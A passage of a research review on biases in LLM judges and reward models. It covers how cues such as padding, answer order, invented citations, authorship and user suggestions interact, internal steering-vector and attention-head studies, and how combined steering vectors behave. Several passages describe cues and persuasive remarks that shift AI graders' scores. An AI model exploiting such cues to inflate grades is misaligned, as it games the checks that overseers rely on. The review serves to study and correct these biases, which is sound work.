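The paper also suggests that background fit strengthens the combined effect of emotion and remorse. That claim depends on the coefficient for the product of all three, which was positive for 16 models but not significant for any of them. The estimates are unstable because a product of ratings is closely correlated with the ratings themselves. For GPT-4o Mini, for example, the coefficient was +8.3 for background fit and −7.9 for emotion times fit, and much of one may offset the other.

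### Cues whose effect depends on the item

A cue may also have more influence on some items than on others. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested how a judge's earlier verdicts in a conversation affect its next one. Twelve models judged 63 items by answering yes or no to whether code was ready for use, a forum comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each model judged every item both in a new conversation and after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts, which were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split. The study used 84,088 responses.

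The probability of an answer shifted by 5.4 percentage points on average, but the shift depended strongly on how certain the model had been. It averaged 4.1 points when a model had given the same answer in every usable run without a history, and 13.5 points for the items on which the model had been least certain. These two effects were 0.15 and 0.36 standard deviations.

This is good evidence that verdicts on uncertain items are easier to change, but not that the history has a stronger effect on the judge's underlying preference for those items. A fall of 0.55 in the log-odds lowers a 50% probability by about 13.5 points and a 94% probability by about 4. A judge with a 94% chance of answering "yes" would still have a better than even chance of doing so in all of ten trials. The same shift in log-odds on both kinds of item could therefore produce much of the observed difference.

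Temkit also found that the effect of a mostly positive or negative history depended on whether the item was clearly good, clearly bad or ambiguous (p < .001). This interaction has the same problem, since a model that already rejects an item every time can't reject it more often. The direction of the average shift is also unclear, because the paper describes it as towards "no" but its formula implies a shift towards "yes". In a follow-up on code with GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, both positive and negative histories raised the probability of "yes".

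The shift was about the same after 50 earlier verdicts as after 5, and the rank correlation between the length of the history and the shift was −0.001. A model that added a fixed amount for every earlier verdict would therefore predict the shift badly, even though only one kind of cue is involved. Llama 3.2 3B was a partial exception. Its probability of "yes" rose by a further 0.04 after a longer negative history and 0.13 after a longer positive one.

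*Label Over Logic?* (2026) crossed the claimed source of a comment with whether it contained a logical fallacy. Human ratings showed a significant interaction (p < .001). The source changed ratings of fallacious comments but hardly affected those of sound ones. People may rely on the source only when the reasoning is weak, though ratings of sound comments may also have had less room to move on the scale. The labels had little effect on the language models' ratings, so an interaction in people is weak evidence of the same interaction in a model.

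*LUCID* (2026) states that the biases of GPT-5-mini are "not additive" when it grades the steps of a solution. The grader accepted too few correct steps. Its acceptance rate was 6.7 to 10.1 percentage points too low for steps of up to 200 characters and about 30 points too low for longer steps. The largest error, 43.9 points, was for steps in the last fifth of a solution that restated earlier material.

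These figures describe errors in existing solutions, and the researchers did not vary the length, position and type of step independently. Longer steps tend to come later, and many of them are computations. "Position" here means where a step falls in a solution, not the order of two answers in a prompt. The errors follow a clear pattern, but their uneven size could come from differences in difficulty or from the use of percentage points. Testing a long and a short version of the same step in different positions would separate these explanations.

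### Designs that combine cues without crossing them

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) separates three parts of a message from supposed peers: repetition, attribution to named people, and labels that give those people authority. Attribution lowered the judges' average blind ratings of the final answers by 0.07 to 0.15 points, and authority labels lowered them by a further 0.03 to 0.04. Repetition had little effect. The study compares only four of the eight possible combinations, so it doesn't show whether the authority labels would have had the same effect without the other parts.

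Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, use "compositional bias" to mean a judge's failure to combine the question, the image and the answer when it grades, not several biases acting at once. A judge has this bias if, for example, it gives a high score to a description of a photograph after the photograph has been replaced by a black rectangle. The benchmark contains 1,804 items and nine types of change, and the researchers tested 26 models. They examined position, verbosity and self-preference separately. Judges that were more vulnerable to position bias also tended to be more vulnerable to verbosity bias, but this correlation across judges does not show that the two biases interact within a judge.

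Three of the nine changes do nearly form a factorial design, because they remove the image, the question or both. Lee and colleagues report the fall in score as a share of the largest possible fall, so 0 means no fall and 1 means a fall to the lowest score. The sum of the two separate falls can be compared with the fall when both are missing:

| Judge | Image removed | Question removed | Sum | Both removed |
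|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.266 | 0.602 | 0.913 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.211 | 0.403 | 0.200 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.912 | 0.278 | 1.190 | 0.988 |
| Average of all judges | 0.287 | 0.317 | 0.604 | 0.547 |

The average effect is close to additive, but the effects for individual judges are not. Qwen penalised the loss of both far more than the sum of its penalties for each loss alone, while GPT-5.1 penalised it no more than the loss of one. Gemini's combined fall could not exceed 1, so we can learn little from its figures. The comparison assumes that the three tests used similar items, and the measure counts a rise in score as no change. A good judge should lower its score when essential evidence is missing, so these are not interactions between unwanted biases. They do show that large interactions of opposite sign can average out to near zero.

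*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of persuasive remarks in maths answers. The strongest pairs raised scores by more than the sum of the two remarks' separate effects, but the paper tabulates only the top ten pairs for one judge, Qwen 2.5 14B.

### Pairs that remain untested

No known published experiment crosses any two of padding, order, citations and actual authorship and reports their interaction. The evidence on each pair comes from separate tests, statistical adjustments or data that nobody has analysed for an interaction.

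*Polyrating* at least put length and position in the same model, with a separate term for each. It found that position mattered far less to human judges, at about 3 rating points, than to LLM judges. The two are also easy to confuse. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reported that the apparent side effects of bias corrections became smaller and less consistent after it separated an answer's length from its position in the prompt.

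The closest evidence on length and authorship is a statistical adjustment in *Play Favorites* (2025), which added a separate length term for each judge. Its estimates of self-preference and family preference hardly changed, so differences in length do not explain those preferences. But a length term alone would not detect whether a judge favours its own family more strongly among long answers than among short ones.

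Authority has been tested only separately from other cues, for example by Lukassen and colleagues. The authorship labels in Chae and colleagues' experiments identify who made the work, not whether an expert supports it, so those experiments don't test authority in combination with other cues.

| Pair of cues | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Length and position | *Polyrating* estimates both together | A term for their interaction |
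| Length and authority | Lukassen and colleagues test each separately | Answers with both padding and citations |
| Length and authorship | *Play Favorites* adjusts for length | Family preference at different lengths |
| Position and authority | Lukassen and colleagues test each separately | The effect of a citation in each place |
| Position and authorship | Awuni and colleagues vary both | Family preference in each place |
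| Authority and authorship | Chae and colleagues vary the claimed and actual author | Citations in answers by different models |

The gap is wider for reward models, for which no crossed test has been found. Only the three pairs of cues that exclude position apply to reward models that read one answer at a time. The closest work is *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which reports a statistical link between length and sycophancy in model responses, though the link depends on how sycophancy is measured. Responses that endorsed the user were 124.5 characters shorter on average, but a measure based on the verdict showed no reliable association with length. These correlations are between features of responses, so they don't show how a reward model combines the two.

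The three pairs of cues that include position would be the easiest to test. Many researchers already show judges every pair of answers in both orders and then average the results. If they reported the effect of padding, a citation or shared family separately for each order, they would provide the missing interactions without collecting new judgements.

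## Whether different biases use the same machinery inside the model

When nobody has tested two cues together, researchers can look for indirect evidence inside the grader. If padding and citations change the grade through the same internal components, they have more opportunity to interact than if they work through separate ones. Researchers can only inspect models whose weights are public, so nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

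Suppose padding and a citation each add 1 to the same internal signal, such as an estimate of how thorough the answer is. If the grade rises in proportion to the signal, the two effects add. If the grade levels off as the signal grows, the effects saturate, meaning that together they add less than the sum of their separate effects. If only the part of the signal above 0.8 counts toward the grade, each cue adds 0.2 alone but the two together add 1.2, so they reinforce each other. Biases that share a component can therefore add, saturate or reinforce each other, and we can't predict which just from knowing that they share it.

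Two biases that use separate components are more likely to add up, but they can still interact. The judge gives a single grade, so their effects must be combined at some point, and a later layer can respond to the combination, for example by penalising a citation only in a padded answer. Language models also rescale their activations between layers, which can link otherwise unrelated cues. For example, if the first number in an activation of (3, 4) tracks padding and the second tracks citations, rescaling it to length one gives (0.60, 0.80). If more padding raises the first number to 6, the rescaled activation is (0.83, 0.55), so the citation number falls although the citation hasn't changed. Real activations have thousands of entries, so one cue changes the total length far less than in this example.

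### Seven biases inside LLM judges

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for the directions behind seven biases. The cues for these biases are length, citations, the model that supposedly wrote the answer, the opinion of earlier reviewers, tone, a claim that someone revised the answer, and the author's social identity. The paper did not test position bias or self-preference.

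They took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks and collected answers from six models. For each bias, they made a favourable and an unfavourable version of every answer. For authority, the favourable version contains an invented citation, while the unfavourable one has "citation needed" tags and a note that no source supports the claims. For length, one version is slightly longer than the original and the other slightly shorter. Human raters compared samples of the changed answers with the originals for six of the seven biases and saw almost no difference in quality.

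Seven judges then scored the answers from 1 to 10: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. On average, the unfavourable cues lowered scores by 0.36 (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B), while most favourable cues had little effect. With Llama-3.1-8B, a note that most reviewers disliked the answer lowered the score by 1.56 points, the missing-citation tags by 0.79 and shortening by 0.60. Padding raised the score by only 0.16 points and an invented citation by 0.02. A note that most reviewers *liked* the answer also lowered the score, by 0.46 points.

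These results limit what we can conclude from the internal analysis. It mostly covers penalties, such as the one for unsupported claims, and a judge that rewards padding or invented citations may do so through a different mechanism.

The researchers examined the internal activations of three of the judges, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, and ran most of the detailed tests on Llama. For each original answer and its altered version, they recorded the activation at every layer at the last token before the score. To find a bias's direction in activation space, they used only the pairs in which the cue had moved the score at least two points the expected way. With some methods, they summarised the differences between the two activations in each pair. With others, they found the boundary that best separated the original answers from the most strongly displaced altered ones.

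They then used the directions as steering vectors. Adding the missing-citation vector to the activations of unaltered answers shifted Llama's scores by 1.62 points, while random vectors of the same length shifted them by 0.21. These figures measure how far the scores have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Subtracting a vector from answers that contained the cue undid 52% to 62% of the shift for the three biases tested, and 45% to 54% on answers not used to find the vector.

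Because steering works both ways, the directions are more than a by-product of the biased score. This doesn't show that the model normally uses them in this way, and Xu and colleagues limit their claim accordingly. They chose the strength of each vector to produce the largest shift that still kept the scores valid and their order reasonably intact, so the size of the steered effect doesn't measure the bias. The steered shift of 1.62 points is about twice what the missing-citation text itself produced in the same test.

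A simple predictor built on the directions also estimated which altered answers would lose at least one point, on three benchmarks not used to build it. Given one answer that lost a point and one that did not, it ranked them correctly 82% of the time, compared with about 63% for GPT-4o mini, which was given only the text.

### Dimensions and swapped vectors

A single direction does not fully describe each bias. At layer 25 of Llama, the researchers measured how the displacement caused by a cue varied from answer to answer. The main direction accounted for 39% to 47% of this variation, depending on the bias, and the top five together accounted for 83.5% to 89.1%. The researchers therefore estimated that each bias has three to five dimensions, out of the 4,096 in the activation. The calculation first subtracts the average displacement, which may add another dimension.

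Two biases with the same number of dimensions don't necessarily share any of them. To test for overlap, the researchers swapped the vectors. They took the layer and strength chosen for one unfavourable cue but inserted the vector of another cue, and averaged the result over three such replacements. They did this for four cues in Llama, and length was not among them. The table shows the shift in scores:

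| Unfavourable cue | Its own vector | Another cue's vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations missing | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Reviewers disliked it | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author is an extremist | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Nobody reviewed it | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

The wrong vector had 2.8 to 4.5 times the effect of a random one, but the right vector had 2.2 to 2.5 times the effect of the wrong one. Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases share a low-dimensional space in which each has its own direction.

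The shared part may have little to do with bias. Every vector in the table comes from cases where the score fell by at least two points, so each should contain whatever normally accompanies a low score. The swaps were also made at the last layer, just before the model converts its activation into a score. Any two vectors that lower the score are likely to overlap there, even if the model processes the cues differently in earlier layers. A vector taken from answers that score badly because they are wrong would be a useful control. If it worked as well as another cue's vector, the overlap would reflect low scores in general.

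The type-specific part is also less certain for citations than it looks in the table. The 1.62 comes from a different extraction method and layer than the swaps. With the method used for the swaps, the citation vector's best result was 0.84, at layer 15, not much more than the 0.71 from other cues' vectors. The other three rows don't have this problem.

The paper doesn't report the angles between different biases, which would help answer this question. It does report how much different estimates of the same bias overlap, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (right angles) to 1 (identical directions). Estimates from different families of methods overlapped by only 0.55 to 0.65. If a vector's effect depended only on how far it pointed along the right direction, the swap results would imply an overlap of about 0.4 to 0.45 between different biases. That would be substantial compared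 with the overlap between estimates of the same bias, but the assumption is strong.

Other evidence in the paper favours at least partly separate routes. On a two-dimensional map of the displacements caused by different cues, the cues were easier to tell apart in deeper layers. The strength of the cues also depended on the subject. On medical research questions, missing citations lowered the scores of Llama's answers by 1.25 points, and the note about an extremist author lowered them by 0.56. On social reasoning puzzles, missing citations lowered the scores by 0.32 and the note by 1.86. If each cue always contributed the same amount to a shared signal, this reversal could not occur, so the model must treat the cues differently before any common stage.

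The study did not give the judge two cues at once or add two vectors together. Its results show partial overlap between some penalties, but not whether the penalties add, reinforce each other or saturate when combined.

### Distinct directions for cues in multiple-choice questions

Two papers by overlapping teams examine whether biases share machinery in models that answer questions rather than grade answers. Both use multiple-choice questions with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as the user's remark "I think the answer is B". In both, a "flip" means that a model answers correctly without the cue but chooses the cued option with it.

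*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) covers seven cues in models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families. The cues include a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer that the model supposedly gave, a worked example with a wrong label, and a remark about one of the wrong options that has no bearing on the question. For each cue, the researchers averaged the activations on prompts where the cue changed the model's answer and subtracted the average for prompts where the model kept its answer.

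The resulting directions worked on new data. A direction found on three datasets separated flips from resisted cues on a fourth, with an average ranking accuracy of 69% to 82% depending on the model. When subtracted at a strength that kept at least 90% of correct answers, the direction reversed 7% to 20% of flips, compared with under 5% for a random direction.

Whether two cues had similar directions depended on the model. Four of the cues formed a tight group in Qwen2.5-7B but not in Llama-3.1-8B:

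| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap within the group of four cues | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Average overlap between other cues | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Flips reversed by the cue's own direction | 29.2% | 18.5% |
| Flips reversed by another cue's direction | 21.9% | 13.3% |
| Flips reversed by a random direction | 0.8% | 4.4% |

The researchers chose the group because it stood out in Qwen, which partly explains the size of the Qwen overlap. But the difference between the models also appeared in a separate test that used one cue's direction to predict flips caused by another cue. Within the group, the average ranking accuracy was 79% in Qwen and 55% in Llama (chance is 50%).

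The lower half of the table is harder to reconcile with separate machinery. In Llama, the directions for different cues are almost at right angles on average, yet using another cue's direction reversed three-quarters as many flips as using the cue's own. (These reversal rates are higher than the earlier 7% to 20% for Llama because the researchers used a stronger intervention here.) The measured overlap may be low because they calculated it from the activations of all layers joined into one long list. Two directions could agree in the few layers that determine the answer but disagree elsewhere, which would leave their total overlap close to zero.

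Similar-looking cues can also have different directions. A user's suggestion and a fake earlier answer both give the model an answer to stick to, but the overlap between their directions ranged from −0.25 in Llama to 0.40 in Gemma. The July paper concludes that cue-induced biases don't share a single representation. The differences in direction support this, but one cue's direction also worked for another cue, which suggests that the biases have something in common.

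### Shared attention heads

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, October 2026) looks at components instead of directions. An attention head is a component of a layer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. It gives each token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on a mix of their information in those proportions. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads.

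The researchers ran the model on a question with and without its cue. They then repeated the run with the cue, but replaced the output of chosen attention heads at the final token with their output from the run without the cue. If the model returned to the correct answer, those heads had carried some of the cue's effect. The researchers ranked heads by how many flipped answers each one corrected when replaced alone, then replaced the top eight together.

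Across four cues, the eight heads reversed 92% of test flips in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B. Random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. One in five of Llama's test flips had also been used to select the heads, so its figure is probably slightly too high. In Qwen2.5-14B, eight heads reversed only 44% and sixteen reversed 58%, so the effect is spread more widely in that model.

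To check whether a set of eight heads simply combined two for each cue, the team selected heads using three cues and tested them on the fourth. These heads reversed 81% to 98% of the fourth cue's flips in Llama and 60% to 75% in Gemma-2-9B, while random sets reversed 1% to 6% on average. This is strong evidence that the cues act largely through the same heads in these two models.

Some of the heads may belong to a general route to the answer. The researchers distinguish "readers", which attend mainly to the letter of the cued option, from "writers", which strongly affect the answer but usually attend elsewhere. In Gemma-2-2b, replacing three readers reversed 17 of 76 flips, but only 1 when the writers' outputs stayed fixed, so the readers' influence passes through the writers. Replacing three random heads from nearby layers showed the same pattern, reversing 10 flips normally and 3 with the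 writers fixed. The writers therefore seem to pass on whatever reaches them, including information unrelated to the cue.

Shared machinery can also make several biases grow together during training. Gupta and colleagues compared models before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. The cues had a larger effect after this stage in 19 of 20 combinations of model and cue. The team then swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the two versions of Tulu-3-8B, and did the same for OLMo-2-7B. The swap moved the effect of the user's suggestion in each version 61% to 73% of the way to its level in the other. For two other cues, the shift was 48% to 78% in the three cases where the two versions differed measurably. Biases that grow together need not interact on a single question, since training may have increased each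 effect separately.

### How shared heads and distinct directions fit together

The papers contrast most sharply on Llama-3.1-8B. The directions for a user's suggestion and a fake earlier answer point slightly away from each other, with an overlap of −0.25, but the same eight heads account for most of both effects. Heads selected without using the fake earlier answer still reversed 98% of the flips it caused.

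These findings are compatible because one head can write many different vectors. Suppose a user's suggestion makes a set of heads write (1, 2), while a fake earlier answer makes them write (1, −1). Only the first number affects the choice of option, and both cues raise it by 1. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.32, so someone comparing directions would call them distinct. Restoring the heads' normal output would still remove both effects completely.

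The papers also make different comparisons. The July directions separate prompts where a cue succeeded from prompts where it failed, so they may reflect whatever determines whether that particular cue succeeds. The October experiment compares the same question with and without the cue, so it finds the parts of the model that carry the cue's effect once it succeeds. Different circumstances could determine whether each cue succeeds, even if all the cues act through the same heads.

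The October paper undercuts the July paper's claim that these biases come largely from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The July paper based that claim on four of five base models hardly ever flipping. But four of the six base models in the October paper could barely answer questions correctly in chat format, so they had few correct answers to flip. In plain text, base models often followed cues, and assistant training significantly lowered the flip rate in four of six models. The heads seem to exist before that training, although about 200 ordinary examples of assistant dialogue were enough to make a base model follow cues in chat format too.

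Two cues could saturate if they act through the same attention heads, because a head's weights add up to 1 and more weight on one cue leaves less for everything else. Suppose a head gives half its weight to a single cue and half to the rest of the prompt. If an equally strong second cue is added, each of the three gets a third. The two cues together then receive 67% of the weight, instead of the 100% that simple addition would predict. Real models have many heads, and a later layer could amplify the combined signal, so this example doesn't settle the direction of the interaction. Neither paper compared the joint effect of two cues pointing to the same option with their separate effects.

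### From answer cues to grader biases

Unlike padding, citations and authorship, each of these cues points to a particular option, and the shared heads work partly by finding that option's letter. The heads matter much less when there is no letter to find. On open-ended questions where the user stated a wrong belief, replacing these heads reversed 15.6% of flips in Gemma-2-2b and 7.1% in Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing the best random sets of heads in Llama reversed nearly as many, 5.4%.

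The results could still apply to some kinds of judging. A judge that compares two answers often responds with "A" or "B", much like a model answering a multiple-choice question. A note that most reviewers preferred answer B would probably work like a user's suggestion. Padding is different because it doesn't name an option, and a judge that scores one answer from 1 to 10 has no options to choose between. The July team left out position bias because the test for it uses the format of an LLM judge. None of these studies examined a reward model.

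Researchers could run the October experiment on a judge with grader biases. They would find the heads that carry the penalty for missing citations, then measure how much restoring those heads reduces the penalty for short answers. To measure an interaction, they would compare average scores for answers with neither cue, each cue alone, and both. If restoring the shared heads shrank the interaction and restoring random heads did not, the shared heads would be a likely cause of it. Xu and colleagues' matched answers would work for most of this, but researchers would need to add a version with both cues.

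### Self-preference and legitimate judgement

The machinery behind a bias may also make a model more accurate. In the October paper, Gupta and colleagues cut Gemma-2-2b's attention to a user's suggestion to a tenth. This removed 75% of the flips that wrong suggestions had added, but also 76% of the accuracy that correct suggestions had added.

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) met a similar problem in *Breaking the Mirror* when they tried to remove self-preference from a judge. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's. As in Chen and colleagues' method, three outside models (Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) decided which summary was better. The judge's preference for its own summary counted as justified if the majority agreed and unjustified if not. In a third group of cases, the judge and the majority both preferred GPT-3.5's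 summary.

The researchers built steering vectors in two ways, each with and without labels telling the judge which summary was its own. One method subtracted the average activation in biased cases from the average in unbiased ones. The other adjusted a vector step by step until the judge chose GPT-3.5's summary in cases where it had wrongly chosen its own. For comparison, they fine-tuned the judge on examples of better choices. The table shows the share of verdicts each method reversed. A perfect correction would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the other two.

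| Method | Unjustified choice of own summary | Justified choice of own summary | Justified choice of GPT-3.5's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, labels | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Averaged vector, no labels | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector, labels | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Optimised vector, no labels | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the unjustified choices, while a reminder in the prompt reversed none. But the vectors also reversed 47% to 93% of the justified choices. The averaged vectors seem to push the judge away from its own summary almost regardless of quality. Fine-tuning reversed only half as many unjustified choices, but far fewer justified ones. The effect of each method on the judge's overall accuracy depends on how many of its choices are justified and how many are not.

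Barzdukas and colleagues take the failure as a sign that self-preference involves several directions or is not linear. Several directions would fit the three to five dimensions that Xu and colleagues found for other biases. A simpler explanation is that the vectors control which summary the judge picks and contain little information about whether the choice is justified. The optimised vectors learned to favour GPT-3.5's summary in cases where it was better, and the training objective did nothing to preserve the judge's choices in cases where it was worse. A vector can therefore remove nearly all of a bias without isolating the mechanism behind it.

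The experiment included no other cue, so it can't show whether self-preference shares components with verbosity or authority bias. It does show that self-preference is hard to separate from position bias. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and discarded those where the order affected the verdict, but they report that order bias still interfered with the averaged vectors and may explain some of the damage to correct verdicts. If a vector for self-preference also contains part of the judge's response to position, steering along it will change both biases, even if the model normally produces them by separate routes. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest having the judge score each summary on its own, which would remove order from the task.

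## What adding steering vectors shows about adding biases

Researchers, including Xu and colleagues, have found steering vectors for several biases in LLM judges. Adding two of these vectors and measuring how far the grade moves could test whether the biases add, but no known published study has done this in a judge. Researchers have combined vectors for tones, personality traits and languages in models that write text, and they often report that two vectors work worse together than each does alone. Much of this would happen even if the vectors' effects added exactly, so it is weaker evidence for interaction than it may seem.

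### More features than dimensions

A model needs to represent far more features of a text than an activation has numbers. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in small networks that compress a set of features and then reconstruct them. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. One network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it kept only the two most important ones, with their directions at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

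Features can share dimensions in this way because rare features seldom occur together. However, one active feature makes others look slightly active. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31, so a feature with a strength of 1 gives each neighbour a false reading of 0.31. The network can filter out small false readings with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes this filter as essential for reconstructing overlapping features.

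Suppose the network subtracts 0.31 from every reading before it applies the ReLU. This removes a false reading caused by overlap with one active neighbour. But if both of a feature's neighbours are active, its false reading is 0.62, and 0.31 of it remains. Since neither neighbour has an effect alone, the subtraction and ReLU have turned the false readings into an interaction of +0.31.

Papers on superposition often use "interference" to mean the overlap between feature directions. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), for example, uses the word for any two feature directions that are not at right angles. Interference in this sense doesn't imply that the two features interact in their effect on the grade.

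### Overlap without interaction

Suppose a judge's score is a linear readout of its activation h. The judge multiplies each entry of h by a fixed weight and adds the results, which we can write as w·h. Adding two steering vectors, v₁ and v₂, gives:

w·(h + v₁ + v₂) = w·h + w·v₁ + w·v₂

The joint effect is exactly w·v₁ + w·v₂, whatever the angle between the vectors, so the interaction is zero. Overlap instead gives each vector a side effect on the other's trait. In the earlier example, the padding direction (1, 0) and the citation direction (0.6, 0.8) overlap by 0.6. Adding three units of padding and two of citation changes the readings as follows:

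| Reading | Padding vector only | Citation vector only | Both vectors | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | +3.0 | +1.2 | +4.2 | 0 |
| Citation | +1.8 | +2.0 | +3.8 | 0 |

A tester who had measured only each vector's effect on its own trait would expect the readings to rise by 3.0 and 2.0. Seeing them rise by 4.2 and 3.8 instead, the tester might wrongly conclude that the vectors strengthen each other. If the overlap were −0.6, the readings would rise by only 1.8 and 0.2, and the vectors would seem to weaken each other. To avoid both mistakes, the tester has to measure each vector's effect on both traits.

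*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses a simplified language model with a linear readout. Steering changes the model's logits, the raw scores for each possible next token, in proportion to the strength of the vector. Only the final conversion to probabilities is nonlinear, so in a judge of this kind the effects of two vectors would add in log-odds.

In a real model, the activation passes through attention, rescaling and other nonlinear steps after the injection. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the linear formula is therefore only a local approximation. A simple check is to halve both vectors. When the vectors are small, the leading part of the interaction depends on the product of their strengths, so each separate effect should halve, but the interaction should fall to about a quarter. If a large interaction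 nearly vanishes when the vectors shrink, we may learn little from it about cues that change the activation only slightly.

### Interaction without overlap

Rescaling can make even perpendicular vectors interact. Suppose an activation has length 10 and each steering vector pushes it by 6, at right angles to the original activation. The model then divides the result by its total length, and the score is the reading along the sum of the two pushes. (If the pushes are identical, the score is the reading along their shared direction.)

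With one push, the total length is √(10² + 6²) = 11.7, and the score is 6 / 11.7 = 0.51. If the effects added up, two pushes would give a score of 1.03.

| Pushes | Total length | Score | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at right angles to each other | √(10² + 6² + 6²) = 13.1 | 12 / 13.1 = 0.92 | −0.11 |
| Two identical | √(10² + 12²) = 15.6 | 12 / 15.6 = 0.77 | −0.26 |

Both pairs are sub-additive because each push lengthens the activation and so shrinks the other's share of it. The angle affects only how sub-additive they are. If each push had length 1 instead of 6, one push alone would give a score of 0.10, and the interactions would be only −0.001 and −0.003. Steering experiments often use the strongest push that still leaves the text coherent, which makes such interactions especially likely.

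### Adding tones and personality traits

In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) measured the angles between vectors for five tones of voice. At layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B, the cosine was −0.45 between the concise and expert vectors and 0.46 between the casual and empathetic vectors. Adding the concise and expert vectors at equal length therefore raises each trait's reading by only 55% as much as its own vector would alone. For casual and empathetic, the figure is 146%. Vectors for personality traits also differed in length by a factor of up to 2.8, so the longest can dominate a plain sum. These effects make it harder to get two traits at once, but a purely additive model predicts all of them.

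ORBIT, the method the paper introduces, rotates the activation instead of adding vectors to it. It first builds a small shared subspace (a set of directions) that covers all the chosen traits. At each token, it checks which traits the activation points away from and combines their directions into a target. It then rotates the part of the activation inside the subspace towards the target, keeping that part's length the same and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. An optional push strengthens traits that the rotation barely moves.

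Rotation keeps the length constant, so it avoids the sub-additivity in the rescaling example, but it introduces another kind. If the part inside the subspace has length 5, rotating it fully towards one trait gives that trait a reading of 5, while rotating it towards an equal mix of two perpendicular traits gives each a reading of about 3.5. ORBIT's results therefore can't show whether the original vectors add, though it may be a good way to control a model.

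The main experiments covered three models, five tones and five personality traits. GPT-4o mini rated how strongly each answer expressed the target traits. The table shows the average share of targeted traits that improved on the unsteered model, as a range across the three models and two datasets:

| Method | One trait | Two traits | Three traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed vectors | 93–100% | 29–58% | 28–58% |
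| ORBIT | 96–100% | 53–81% | 39–72% |

The paper's text gives different figures for some of the same tests. For example, for two personality traits in Llama-3.2-3B, it reports 57% for ORBIT instead of 81%, and 32% for summed vectors instead of 42%. Summed vectors do worse than ORBIT on this test in both versions.

The drop in improvement from one trait to two could have causes other than interaction. Ghasemi and colleagues recalibrated the strength of the summed vectors for every combination, choosing the largest value that kept the text coherent. If pairs needed a lower strength, each trait would improve less even if the effects added. The judge also gave the unsteered Llama-3.2-3B a higher average score when it rated two tones at a time (5.06 out of 10) than when it rated one (3.80). Each tone appears in the same number of pairs, so the average should have stayed about the same. The judge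 may rate a tone differently when it also rates another, and a higher starting score leaves less room for improvement.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits in Qwen3-8B, adding both traits' vectors at the same layer and at full strength. Each trait was scored from 0 to 100, and its score was compared with its score under its own vector alone. A pair is constructive if both traits score at least 50 and neither falls by more than 20 points, and destructive if both fall by more than 20. Destructive pairs occurred only among pairs in which the model showed neither trait strongly by default.

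A destructive pair can be additive. Suppose two traits both start at 40, and each vector raises its own trait to 80 and lowers the other to 10. If the effects add, both traits score 40 + 40 − 30 = 50 when both vectors are applied. That is 30 points below each trait's score under its own vector alone, so the pair counts as destructive although the interaction is zero. The published categories can't separate this case from a real interaction because they leave out each vector's effect on the other trait. If Zeng and colleagues scored both traits under each single vector, they could calculate the interaction for all 171 pairs.

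### One layer or several

In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024), combining steering vectors at layer 15 had unexpected effects, often smaller than those of the individual vectors. Some of the combinations were averages, which give each vector a fraction of its original strength, so their effects should be smaller even if the vectors' effects simply add up.

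Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues review the later evidence in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) and find it mixed. One study successfully combined two instructions by injecting their vectors at different layers, but only in one model and on a small set of prompts. Another had partial success combining two behaviours at a single layer.

Kang and colleagues then combined a vector for the answer's language with one for conciseness, injecting each at the layer where it had worked best alone. They tested two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the language vector went into layer 6 and the conciseness vector into layer 14. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular at all layers, with a slight positive overlap in the late ones. Even so, injecting both generally scored lower than simply asking for a short answer in the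 target language, and the results varied widely between languages.

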